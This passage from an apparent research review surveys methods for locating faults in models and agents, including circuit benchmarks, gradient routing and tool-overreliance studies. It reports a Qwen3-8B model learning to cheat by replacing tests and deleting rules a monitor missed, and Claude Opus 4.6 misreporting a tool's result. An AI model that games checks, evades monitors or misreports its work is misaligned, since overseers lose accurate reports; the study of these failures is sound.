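where *m* is the logit difference between the two answers and "nothing" means that every part has been replaced. Suppose the refund model puts "90" ahead of "45" by 2, and replacing everything puts "90" behind by 3. If keeping 1% of the connections puts "90" ahead by 1, then *f* = (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

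MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of *f*, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. The scores can disagree because a network usually contains parts that work against its answer, and a circuit without them may favour the answer more strongly than the whole network does. If *f* were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5, which is good, but CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. CMD is better suited to studying failures, because an investigator also wants to know which parts worked against the wrong answer and why they didn't prevent it.

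Testing every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so most methods estimate each connection's effect from gradients, as in attribution to SAE features. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best overall, with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 on the 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits.

These scores measure how well a circuit imitates the model's output, but a circuit can do that without being the mechanism the model uses. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained another model to do the name task through a circuit they specified. For this model, they report how often a method ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

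| Method | CMD on GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Ranking of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate, second input's activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

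Exact patching imitated GPT-2 best but was the worst at finding the known circuit, usually ranking that circuit's connections below the others. The two columns come from different models, and the researchers gave exact patching fewer examples because it is slow, so the contrast may exaggerate the problem. They also note that exact patching changes one connection at a time, so it can misjudge connections that work together. A low CMD on one model did not guarantee that the same method would find the right connections in another.

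Even the best ranking, which scored 0.81, would leave an investigator with many false leads. On average, 19% of the connections outside the circuit rank above a connection inside it. If there were 1,000 connections outside the circuit, she would expect to pass about 190 of them before reaching a typical connection inside it.

### Finding a named quantity

In MIB's other track, researchers start with a proposed algorithm and look for where the network stores one of its intermediate values. In ordinary column addition, for example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 into the tens column, but adding 30 and 47 does not. If some features of the network hold the carry, copying their values from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

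Distributed alignment search, which generally did best, learns directions in the activations that make the swaps work. On simple multiple-choice questions about colours, it located the position of the right option in Llama 3.1 8B with 77% accuracy, averaged over layers. Selecting individual numbers from the activation vector scored 66%, and selecting SAE features 58%. Across the benchmark, SAE features were no better than individual numbers.

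No method convincingly found the carry. The best average for Llama was 54%, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a form that the methods cannot detect. Because this track has no model with a known answer, nobody knows whether the low scores mean that the methods failed or that the proposed algorithm was wrong.

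The track also leaves out every example that the model gets wrong. It would exclude a case in which a refund model paid $90 instead of $45, so its scores measure how well methods find mechanisms that work. They are not direct evidence that the same methods can locate faulty mechanisms, though the methods may be able to.

Other researchers tried to improve on these results in a competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes three teams' eight new methods for finding circuits. One team discarded connections that helped the answer in some samples of the data and hurt it in others. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of the nine combinations it entered, but 0.45 on the ninth, where an existing method scored 0.09. Another team averaged the scores of four methods and got the best CPR on all three combinations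 it entered. Arad and colleagues name no overall winner because the best method depends on the measure.

None of the new entries has a score on the model with the known circuit. They show that researchers can find small circuits that imitate a model more closely, but not that these circuits are closer to its actual mechanism.

The competition's only entries for locating named quantities added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. They raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but the only one that tried to locate the carry did not improve on the earlier score. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function may find a quantity that the model does not use. For example, if the refund model's activations contain "40 days" and "30 days", such a function could compute "returned late" from them even if the model never compares the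 two numbers. The simpler of the new functions did about as well as the more flexible one, so it is the safer choice.

### Several circuits for one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for a program to test nearly every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

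The researchers removed different sets of neurons and connections and ran what was left. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms and used the same kind of swap as MIB. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match them to neurons.

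As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four operations didn't reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

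Many of these circuits probably overlap heavily, and the test for a circuit was fairly weak. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on its own, even if parts outside it mattered in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules that would also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them should show why.

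Given this result, an investigator who finds a small circuit that reproduces the "$90" has found one sufficient account of the failure, but she can't yet call it *the* cause, as is commonly done. Suppose one circuit applies the old policy's 60-day limit, while another grants a full refund to anyone who writes politely. Both could reproduce the answer on every request she has tried. They would give different answers to a rude customer with the same jacket, so she should test that request next.

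Some rival accounts may agree on every request a developer can think of. Méloux and colleagues consider the practical view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The developer could accept this for a repair, because changing a certain head turns "$90" into "$45" whichever circuit she believes in. But that result wouldn't establish where the error began, as the fact-editing experiments showed.

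Pipelines have a milder form of the same problem, but an engineer can decide whether the retriever or the checker is at fault by reading their instructions, which the parts of a trained network do not have.

### Mistakes planted in a transformer's code

Some parts of a monolithic model have a specification, because programmers wrote the code that connects and runs them. For example, the code determines which tokens an attention head can use and how the network stores earlier results for reuse. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, inserted faults into these parts and tested whether a program could identify the component responsible.

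The tests used seven small transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, with at most 125 million parameters each. The 52 kinds of change covered 45 root causes in 12 categories, such as attention masks, positional information and the feed-forward (MLP) layers. One change gave the model access to future tokens it was supposed to predict. Others swapped two of an attention head's matrices, removed a skip connection, or made the model read stored results from the wrong position. Each faulty run contained one mistake.

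The researchers fine-tuned every faulty model five times alongside a correct copy, and kept a fault only if it made performance worse all five times. This removed 18% of the faults in models like BERT, which read a whole text at once, and 45% in models like GPT-2, which predict the next token. The benchmark therefore leaves out the faults with the weakest effects, which would probably be the hardest to locate.

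Their program, DEFault++, records measurements of each component during fine-tuning, such as how widely attention is spread and how much the weights change. It combines them using a map of which components feed into which, and a trained classifier then decides whether there is a fault, which category it belongs to and what caused it. In tests on combinations of model and task that it had not trained on, the results were:

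| Decision | BERT-type models (F1) | GPT-type models (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Which category? | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Which root cause? | 0.85 | 0.87 |

F1 combines the share of true cases that the program finds with the share of its reports that are correct. On average across the categories, the program named the right category for 84% of faults in the BERT-type models and 86% in the GPT-type models. Guessing would be right less than 10% of the time. Language models score much lower when they look for the decisive step in an agent's trace, but this program had trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of fault.

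DEFault++ did less well on real bugs. The researchers reproduced 11 from public software projects. It detected 8 and put all 8 in the right category, but found the root cause of only 4. In one of its successes, a programmer had merged three of an attention layer's matrices into one to save time, but the fine-tuning software went on updating the old matrices, which the model no longer used. Training produced no error message, and the only symptom was that the model's behaviour did not change. DEFault++ traced the problem to those matrices and to the way the software updated them.

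Knowing the right component also seemed to help people when their tool got the root cause wrong. Jahan and colleagues asked 21 people with experience of transformers to choose repairs for four real bugs. The participants chose correctly 57% of the time without the tool's diagnosis and 83% of the time with it, although it gave the wrong root cause for three of the four bugs. With so few people and bugs, this is only a rough estimate of the benefit.

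DEFault++'s explanations are limited even when its diagnoses are accurate. When Jahan and colleagues removed the measurements it had ranked as most important, its diagnoses lost more support than when they removed random ones. This shows what the classifier relied on, but they say it does not establish the true cause of the fault.

A coding fault differs from the learned faults that most interpretability research tries to explain. A programmer can check an attention mask against the design and correct it if it is wrong. DEFault++'s results are therefore evidence that faults are easier to locate where designers have defined the parts, even inside a single network. If the refund model learned a 60-day limit from old conversations, its masks, matrices and stored results may all work as the code specifies. A tool that looks for broken components could correctly report finding none, and the customer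 would still get $90.

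## Single models trained to have separable parts

Developers can train a network so that chosen knowledge or behaviour concentrates in a region they picked beforehand, even though they do not specify how the network carries out its task.

Suppose the shop expects its refund policy to change and trains its model so that last year's conversations mainly affect one reserved block of neurons. When the model refunds $90 for the jacket, an engineer switches the block off and reruns the request. If the answer becomes $45, the model probably learned the 60-day limit from the old conversations. As in a pipeline, she can remove a part with a stated purpose, but she still can't read what the block passed to the rest of the network.

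### Gradient routing

At each training step, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and then adjusts every weight to reduce that error. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask. In its simplest form,

Δ*w* = −*η* × *m* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the loss on one training example and *η* is a small step size. The developer sets *m* to 1 if that part of the network may learn from the example and to 0 if it may not.

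Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, first tried this on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. To check whether the second half also held information about 0 to 4, they trained a separate network to redraw every digit from that half alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

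Topics in ordinary text are harder to separate. In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on web pages and tried to restore what it had lost using two virology texts. The loss ended up 0.18 above its original value on virology but only 0.03 above it on web pages, so the region did hold something specific to virology. But an engineer who switched the region off to diagnose one wrong answer would have learned little, because the model also got worse on ordinary web pages.

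*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduced this damage by switching the region off while the model trained on some of the ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After they removed the region, the model needed about 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, the same amount as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related sciences. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

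### Leakage across the boundary

Developers can rarely label every relevant example. If some of the shop's old conversations have no date, those conversations will train the whole network, and the 60-day limit may end up outside its block. Cloud and colleagues found that routing worked better than this risk suggests. Their proposed explanation, which they call absorption, is that once a region has become good at a subject, it also handles the unlabelled examples, leaving little error for other parts to learn from.

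Shilov and colleagues measured the leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a region reserved for Spanish. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they removed the region, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. It stayed below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These results are encouraging, but two languages are much easier to separate than a shop's old and new refund rules.

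In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried more realistic boundaries by giving an 800-million-parameter model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Their score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. With half the labels missing, removing modules lowered the score on the removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled examples. General text teaches a model something about every subject, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the knowledge leaked. In a separate test on children's stories, a model that had never trained on a particular topic still scored 0.65 on it.

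This design also deliberately lets some of the specialised text update the shared network as well as the module. In the 800-million-parameter model, about half of the batches of that text did so. This makes the model better at the subject, but the model could then keep a mistake from the text after the module is removed.

### Removing a learned form of cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing to a behaviour rather than a subject. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it returned both a solution and the code that tested it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which a monitor detected, or by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, which the monitor did not detect. When the researchers penalised the detected cheating, the model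 learned to delete the rule instead, doing so in about 26% of its answers.

They then dropped the penalty and added two sets of neurons to every MLP layer, one of them removable. Both sets learned from answers the monitor had passed, but only the removable set learned from answers it had flagged. The other set also trained alone on separate programming problems. The model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers before the removable set was taken out, and almost never cheated afterward. It then also solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than before this training.

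This is a strong result by the four tests of a localization. The change removed nearly all of the failure and kept the skill the researchers wanted. To test a rival site, they trained the same two sets of neurons without routing and then removed one set. That model still cheated in about 22% of its answers, so removing some of the new neurons was not enough on its own.

However, the routed model never learned the kind of cheating that the monitor missed, perhaps because the other kind already earned full reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether removal would have stopped the missed kind. Removal did suppress undetected cheating in simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, but the researchers also penalised flagged answers during part of that training.

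A larger experiment is harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming work, half of which contained cheating. When they told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, whereas the original model cheated on about 30%. If the original weights stayed frozen, as in the standard version of the method, the remaining new neurons must have learned to counteract a tendency the original model already had. The removed neurons would then account for only part of the change in behaviour. The result also comes from a single training run, and without the instruction to cheat, most of the methods they compared had similarly low cheating rates.

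### Removable neurons for each document

A developer may want to trace a fault to a particular document in the training data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, in which each of the roughly six million articles has its own combination of 100 neurons per layer, from a pool of 8,000. Two articles share 1.25 of these neurons per layer on average (100 × 100 / 8,000). Another 500 neurons per layer are active for every article.

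The shared neurons receive conflicting updates from all the other articles, so the model stores facts found in only one article mainly in that article's own neurons. When the researchers used the most similar article's neurons instead of the article's own, the model lost most of these facts but kept those found in several articles. It behaved much like a model retrained without the article.

A developer could use the same switch to test whether a document caused a wrong answer, though Ghosal and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown how reliable this would be. The test would probably fail for the 60-day limit if the developer had treated each old conversation as a separate source. Thousands of conversations repeat the limit, so the model would learn it in the shared neurons, and switching off the neurons for any one conversation would change nothing. To make the test work, the developer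 would have to group the conversations by policy before training.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Routing requires developers to choose the contents of each part. OpenAI researchers instead simplified every part by removing most of the connections between parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

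They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, with every other part frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

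Another circuit chooses between one and two closing brackets for a list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. A long list dilutes the average. If two brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. They could identify the step that failed, why it failed, and which inputs would cause the failure. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, though they may not use the same circuit.

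Deleting the circuits' few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, which is a stricter test than checking that the circuits reproduce the right answer. The simplest diagram of the bracket circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. Many nodes, especially in circuits for harder tasks, also do other jobs, so repairing one could affect unrelated behaviour.

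These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes this as a challenge. To partly get around the computation requirement, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type.

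Methods that need less compute may provide some of the same benefits. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons can be active at once instead of removing weights, and reports that a moderately wider network can make up for the lost performance. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that in a model with no special training, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether verbs agreed with their subjects. That is still a lot of neurons to inspect for such a simple rule, but the result weakens the case for using 100 times as much compute.

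### Experts as units of blame

Many current models already have separate parts, which their developers introduced to save computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

*y* = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for experts it did not choose. A log of these choices would show which experts handled each token of the jacket request. It would help to assign blame only if each expert had a distinct job.

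Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts and found that a single neuron in an expert often identified a concept that ordinary models spread over many neurons. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at once. But they picked the best expert in any layer for each concept, which gave mixture-of-experts models more candidates and may have exaggerated their advantage.

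Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found less tidy divisions in six models. For each type of text, such as medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most. Two samples of the same type shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different types shared 15–24%. Between 13% and 23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for only one type. But these neurons made up only 28–40% of each selection, and the experts that held them were also used for other types of text.

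An expert is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for a fault, but attributing the fault to the whole expert is unreliable. If the refund model's mistake involved an expert that also handles delivery dates, switching that expert off might correct the refund but break other answers. The router could also be at fault if it sent the token to the wrong expert. These studies measured what experts usually do, not how often removing one would repair a particular failure.

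### Size and cost

The evidence comes from models of very different sizes:

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Region reserved for biology | 254 million parameters | 5–6% more training computation for the same general performance |
| Removable module for each subject | 5 billion | Up to 10% more active MLP parameters |
| Removable neurons for cheating | 8 billion with reinforcement learning, 32 billion with fine-tuning | Sometimes worse performance on the intended task |
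| Removable neurons for each document | 1 billion | None found on four benchmarks |
| Most weights set to zero | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Experts | About 47 billion | None, since experts save computation |

The routing methods need little enough compute to consider for large models, but developers have to decide before training which kinds of fault they may later want to isolate. A pipeline's log, by contrast, can capture mistakes that nobody anticipated. Weight sparsity does not require developers to predict faults, but it takes far too much compute for a leading model.

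Roland and colleagues also do not know whether training a model to follow instructions, as commercial developers do, would strengthen or erode the separation between its modules. They tested the modules before this step, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They collaborated with Anthropic, which had not applied the method to its production models when they published it in July 2026.

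## The same failure examined from outside and from inside

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found that the model sometimes misreported what a tool had returned, usually when the result was wrong or surprising. They could study this failure both in the record of what the model did and in its activations. Anthropic describes the investigation in the model's system card (February 2026), its published report on the model's abilities and risks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also discuss it in their work on natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

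### A tool that returned 492

In the published example, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to solve it by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. Its system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) included a statement that the user could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, and an instruction to report results accurately.

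| Step | Component | Received | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Its instructions and the problem | A request to run code |
| 2 | Code tool | The code | 492 |
| 3 | Model | Everything above | "491" |

An investigator can see from this trace alone that the 492 reached the model intact and that the false report began at step 3. Which component was at fault depends on whether the standard is correct arithmetic or accurate reporting. The tool got the arithmetic wrong and the model compensated for it, but the model also gave a false report. Repairing the tool would have prevented the false report too, because the two numbers would then have matched.

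The trace does not show why the model wrote 491. The model might have misread the tool's output, relied on its own arithmetic instead, or meant to deceive the user. An engineer could test the second explanation from outside the model by repeating the experiment with a problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the model had been relying on its own arithmetic, it would have no answer to substitute for the tool's.

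When the researchers first looked inside the model, they found active features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether it had intended to mislead the user. The NLA's explanations suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 in advance and later looked back at that answer rather than the tool's. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result.

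An attribution graph supported this account. An "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the question, before it called the tool, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's result. Both features influenced the model's final answer, but the earlier one had more influence. The model could therefore write 491 even though it had read the tool's output correctly.

The deception features were active, but too late to have caused the answer. At the token after "491", an activation oracle described the model as about to complete a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model had used its earlier answer and then recognised that its report was misleading.

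The evidence that the model computed 491 in advance is stronger than the evidence that it did not plan to deceive. Two methods found the early answer, though a more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and see whether the model answers "492". The case against a plan depends largely on finding no sign of one before the answer, and NLA explanations have missed things that a model had stated openly. The account also does not explain why the earlier answer had more influence, or why the model did not correct itself after registering the conflict.

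### When a model believes the tool

Other models often make the opposite mistake and pass on a tool's wrong answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and altered the numbers that a code tool returned. Even on problems the models could usually solve without a tool, they gave the altered number 33.5% of the time. Across the arithmetic problems and a similar web search test, only 4.2% of answers that repeated false content included a warning.

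For some of these failures, the trace contains the kind of evidence that Anthropic had to find in activations. Two Qwen models whose full reasoning is available mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of the arithmetic runs where they gave the altered number, and wrote down the correct value in 64–73%. In the runs where the correct value appears, an investigator can see that the model had the right answer and discarded it. The researchers could get only summaries of the reasoning from GPT and Gemini models. The GPT summaries almost never mentioned the correct value, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the models failed to notice it or the summaries left it out.

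Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the altered numbers when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions differed in other ways, including whether the model could use tools, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap. Still, an engineer who tests a component by pasting a logged message into a chat window could easily fail to reproduce the fault.

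Yang and colleagues also looked inside three open-weight models. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, distinguished correct tool results from altered ones almost perfectly. Half the altered numbers had the wrong sign, which probably made the task easier. Steering made one model, Qwen3-30B, less likely to adopt altered numbers and more accurate. At the strongest setting, however, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right.

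Prompting models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their adoption of altered numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, with no loss of accuracy when the tool was right. The improvement is modest, but a developer can try the prompt without access to the weights.

### Actions that were not on the page

Anthropic had one number to explain and an obvious alternative to compare it with. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies internal methods to a messier problem, the failures of an agent that browsed live websites using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, a program gave the agent a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box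 that was not listed, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

A program can detect all these failures by comparing each action with the list. It could also reject an invalid action and request another, and a well-defined interface makes this kind of check easy. But the check would not explain why the agent kept inventing search boxes.

Inside the model, a linear probe could often detect an invalid action before the model had written anything. Given one prompt that led to an invalid action and one that led to a valid action, it would rank them correctly 80% of the time. The researchers then steered the model using a similar probe, trained at the point where the model begins to specify its target. The steering removed up to 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. In 1,000 actions, that would reduce the invalid ones from 326 to about 96, including 47 caused by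 the steering. An action counted as fixed if it was on the list, whether or not it helped to find the car.

The method depended on the layout of the prompt. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, so the direction they had found partly reflected the layout.

The researchers had less success finding the parts responsible. Changing the best combination of attention heads and MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of the invalid actions, and the most relevant features in an existing SAE had no clear connection to the failure. Activation patching confirmed that the list of actions mattered but did not show which property of the list caused the failure. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history when they corrupted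 the list.

The researchers also had difficulty finding a clean run to compare with a failed one, because runs differ in their pages and histories. When they took a valid step and removed the chosen action from the list, the agent produced an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs diverged within a step.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can detect this failure and steer the model away from it, but cannot explain it. The study covers one small model, and the SAE was trained on ordinary text, not on records of agents at work. Tools made for agents might do better. Still, this failure is more typical of agents' mistakes than a misreported sum is, and the external record was a more reliable way to detect it.

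### A comparison that stayed outside the model

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, February 2026) compared traces with SHAP and LIME, two established methods for explaining predictions. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records how the prediction responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes the prediction on average. Neither method had access to the agent's activations, and the researchers state that they did not aim to provide mechanistic interpretability, so the study does not compare traces with methods that read a model's internals.

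For the trace method, GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline customer-service tasks and marked whether the agent had broken each of six rules. The clearest sign of failure was not keeping consistent track of the situation, which was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This result depends on few runs. That ratio corresponds to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes.

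To apply SHAP, the researchers reduced each run to six yes-or-no marks and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict success from them. SHAP therefore explained the predictions of this second model and not the agent's behaviour. For a model of this kind, the contribution of rule *i* to a run's score is

*φ*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the rule's weight, *x*ᵢ is 1 if the agent broke the rule and 0 otherwise, and *x̄*ᵢ is the average of *x*ᵢ over all runs. Suppose losing track has a weight of −1.5 and happens in 32% of runs. Its contribution is then −1.5 × (1 − 0.32) = −1.02 in every run where it happens, whether the agent lost track at step 3 or step 30. SHAP could not identify the step because the marks did not include it.

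Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can show which rules matter overall but cannot reliably show what went wrong in a particular run. This held for SHAP in their experiment, which provides no evidence about activation patching or attribution graphs. The study also does not measure how often the trace method locates faults correctly, since there were no known faults to check it against. A broken rule is not necessarily a fault. The agent broke the rule about using tools correctly in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones, so correcting those mistakes might not have prevented many failures.

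### What each approach provides

These cases make it possible to compare what an investigator gets from each kind of evidence:

| | Recorded exchanges and replay | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A component, and sometimes a step | A layer, head, feature or token, though several sites may fit equally well |
| Evidence of cause | Change a step and continue the run | Change activations and continue the computation |
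| Guidance for repair | Which prompt, tool or component to change | Sometimes which training data to correct, or which direction to steer |
| Cost | Storing logs and repeating runs | Often training extra networks for each model |
| Access | Complete logs, and a system that can restart from a saved state | The model's weights, or help from its developer |
| Responsible party | Often a component with a known owner | Usually only the model's developer |

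The published accuracy figures measure different things on different tasks, so they cannot show which approach is more precise. TraceElephant counts matches with human labels, ReplayRCA measures how much a proposed action improves an agent's chance of success, and Aghzal and colleagues' 85% is the share of invalid actions that steering eliminated.

The costs are easier to compare, at least roughly. In Chaduvula and colleagues' airline test, the agent runs cost $11.36 for 50 tasks, or about 23 cents each. At that price, the ten continuations that ReplayRCA uses to test one diagnosis would cost at most about $2.30. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning stage for an NLA on the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. The resulting NLA produces explanations for only one layer of one model, but it can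 be used on any number of failures. Replay would be much more expensive with a stronger agent or a longer task, and restoring the earlier state may be impossible if the agent has already sent emails or moved money.

### Separate components with the same faults

Suppose the shop's retriever and checker each fail on 10% of requests. If their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1%. In general, though,

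*P*(both fail) = *P*(retriever fails) × *P*(checker fails, given that the retriever has failed).

If the checker misses half of the retriever's mistakes, both will fail on 5% of requests, five times as many as the designers expected.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each construct a portfolio and another agent acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if they all use the same model, 21 apparently different methods could turn into "a single hidden bet". The agents also call ordinary optimisation programs, which do not share the language model's faults, so the risk is mainly in the steps where agents judge one another's work.

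Using models from different companies helps only partly, because models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a larger set of 349 models, those with the same developer or architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies.

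Some of this agreement arises because certain tasks are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game, misread the same teammate together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Most of this association arose because some teammates were harder to read than others, which mixing models would not change. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a statistical model of their pairwise correlations predicted.

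*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other agents' work, their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. Two models may rarely fail on the same question but still choose the same wrong answer when they do.

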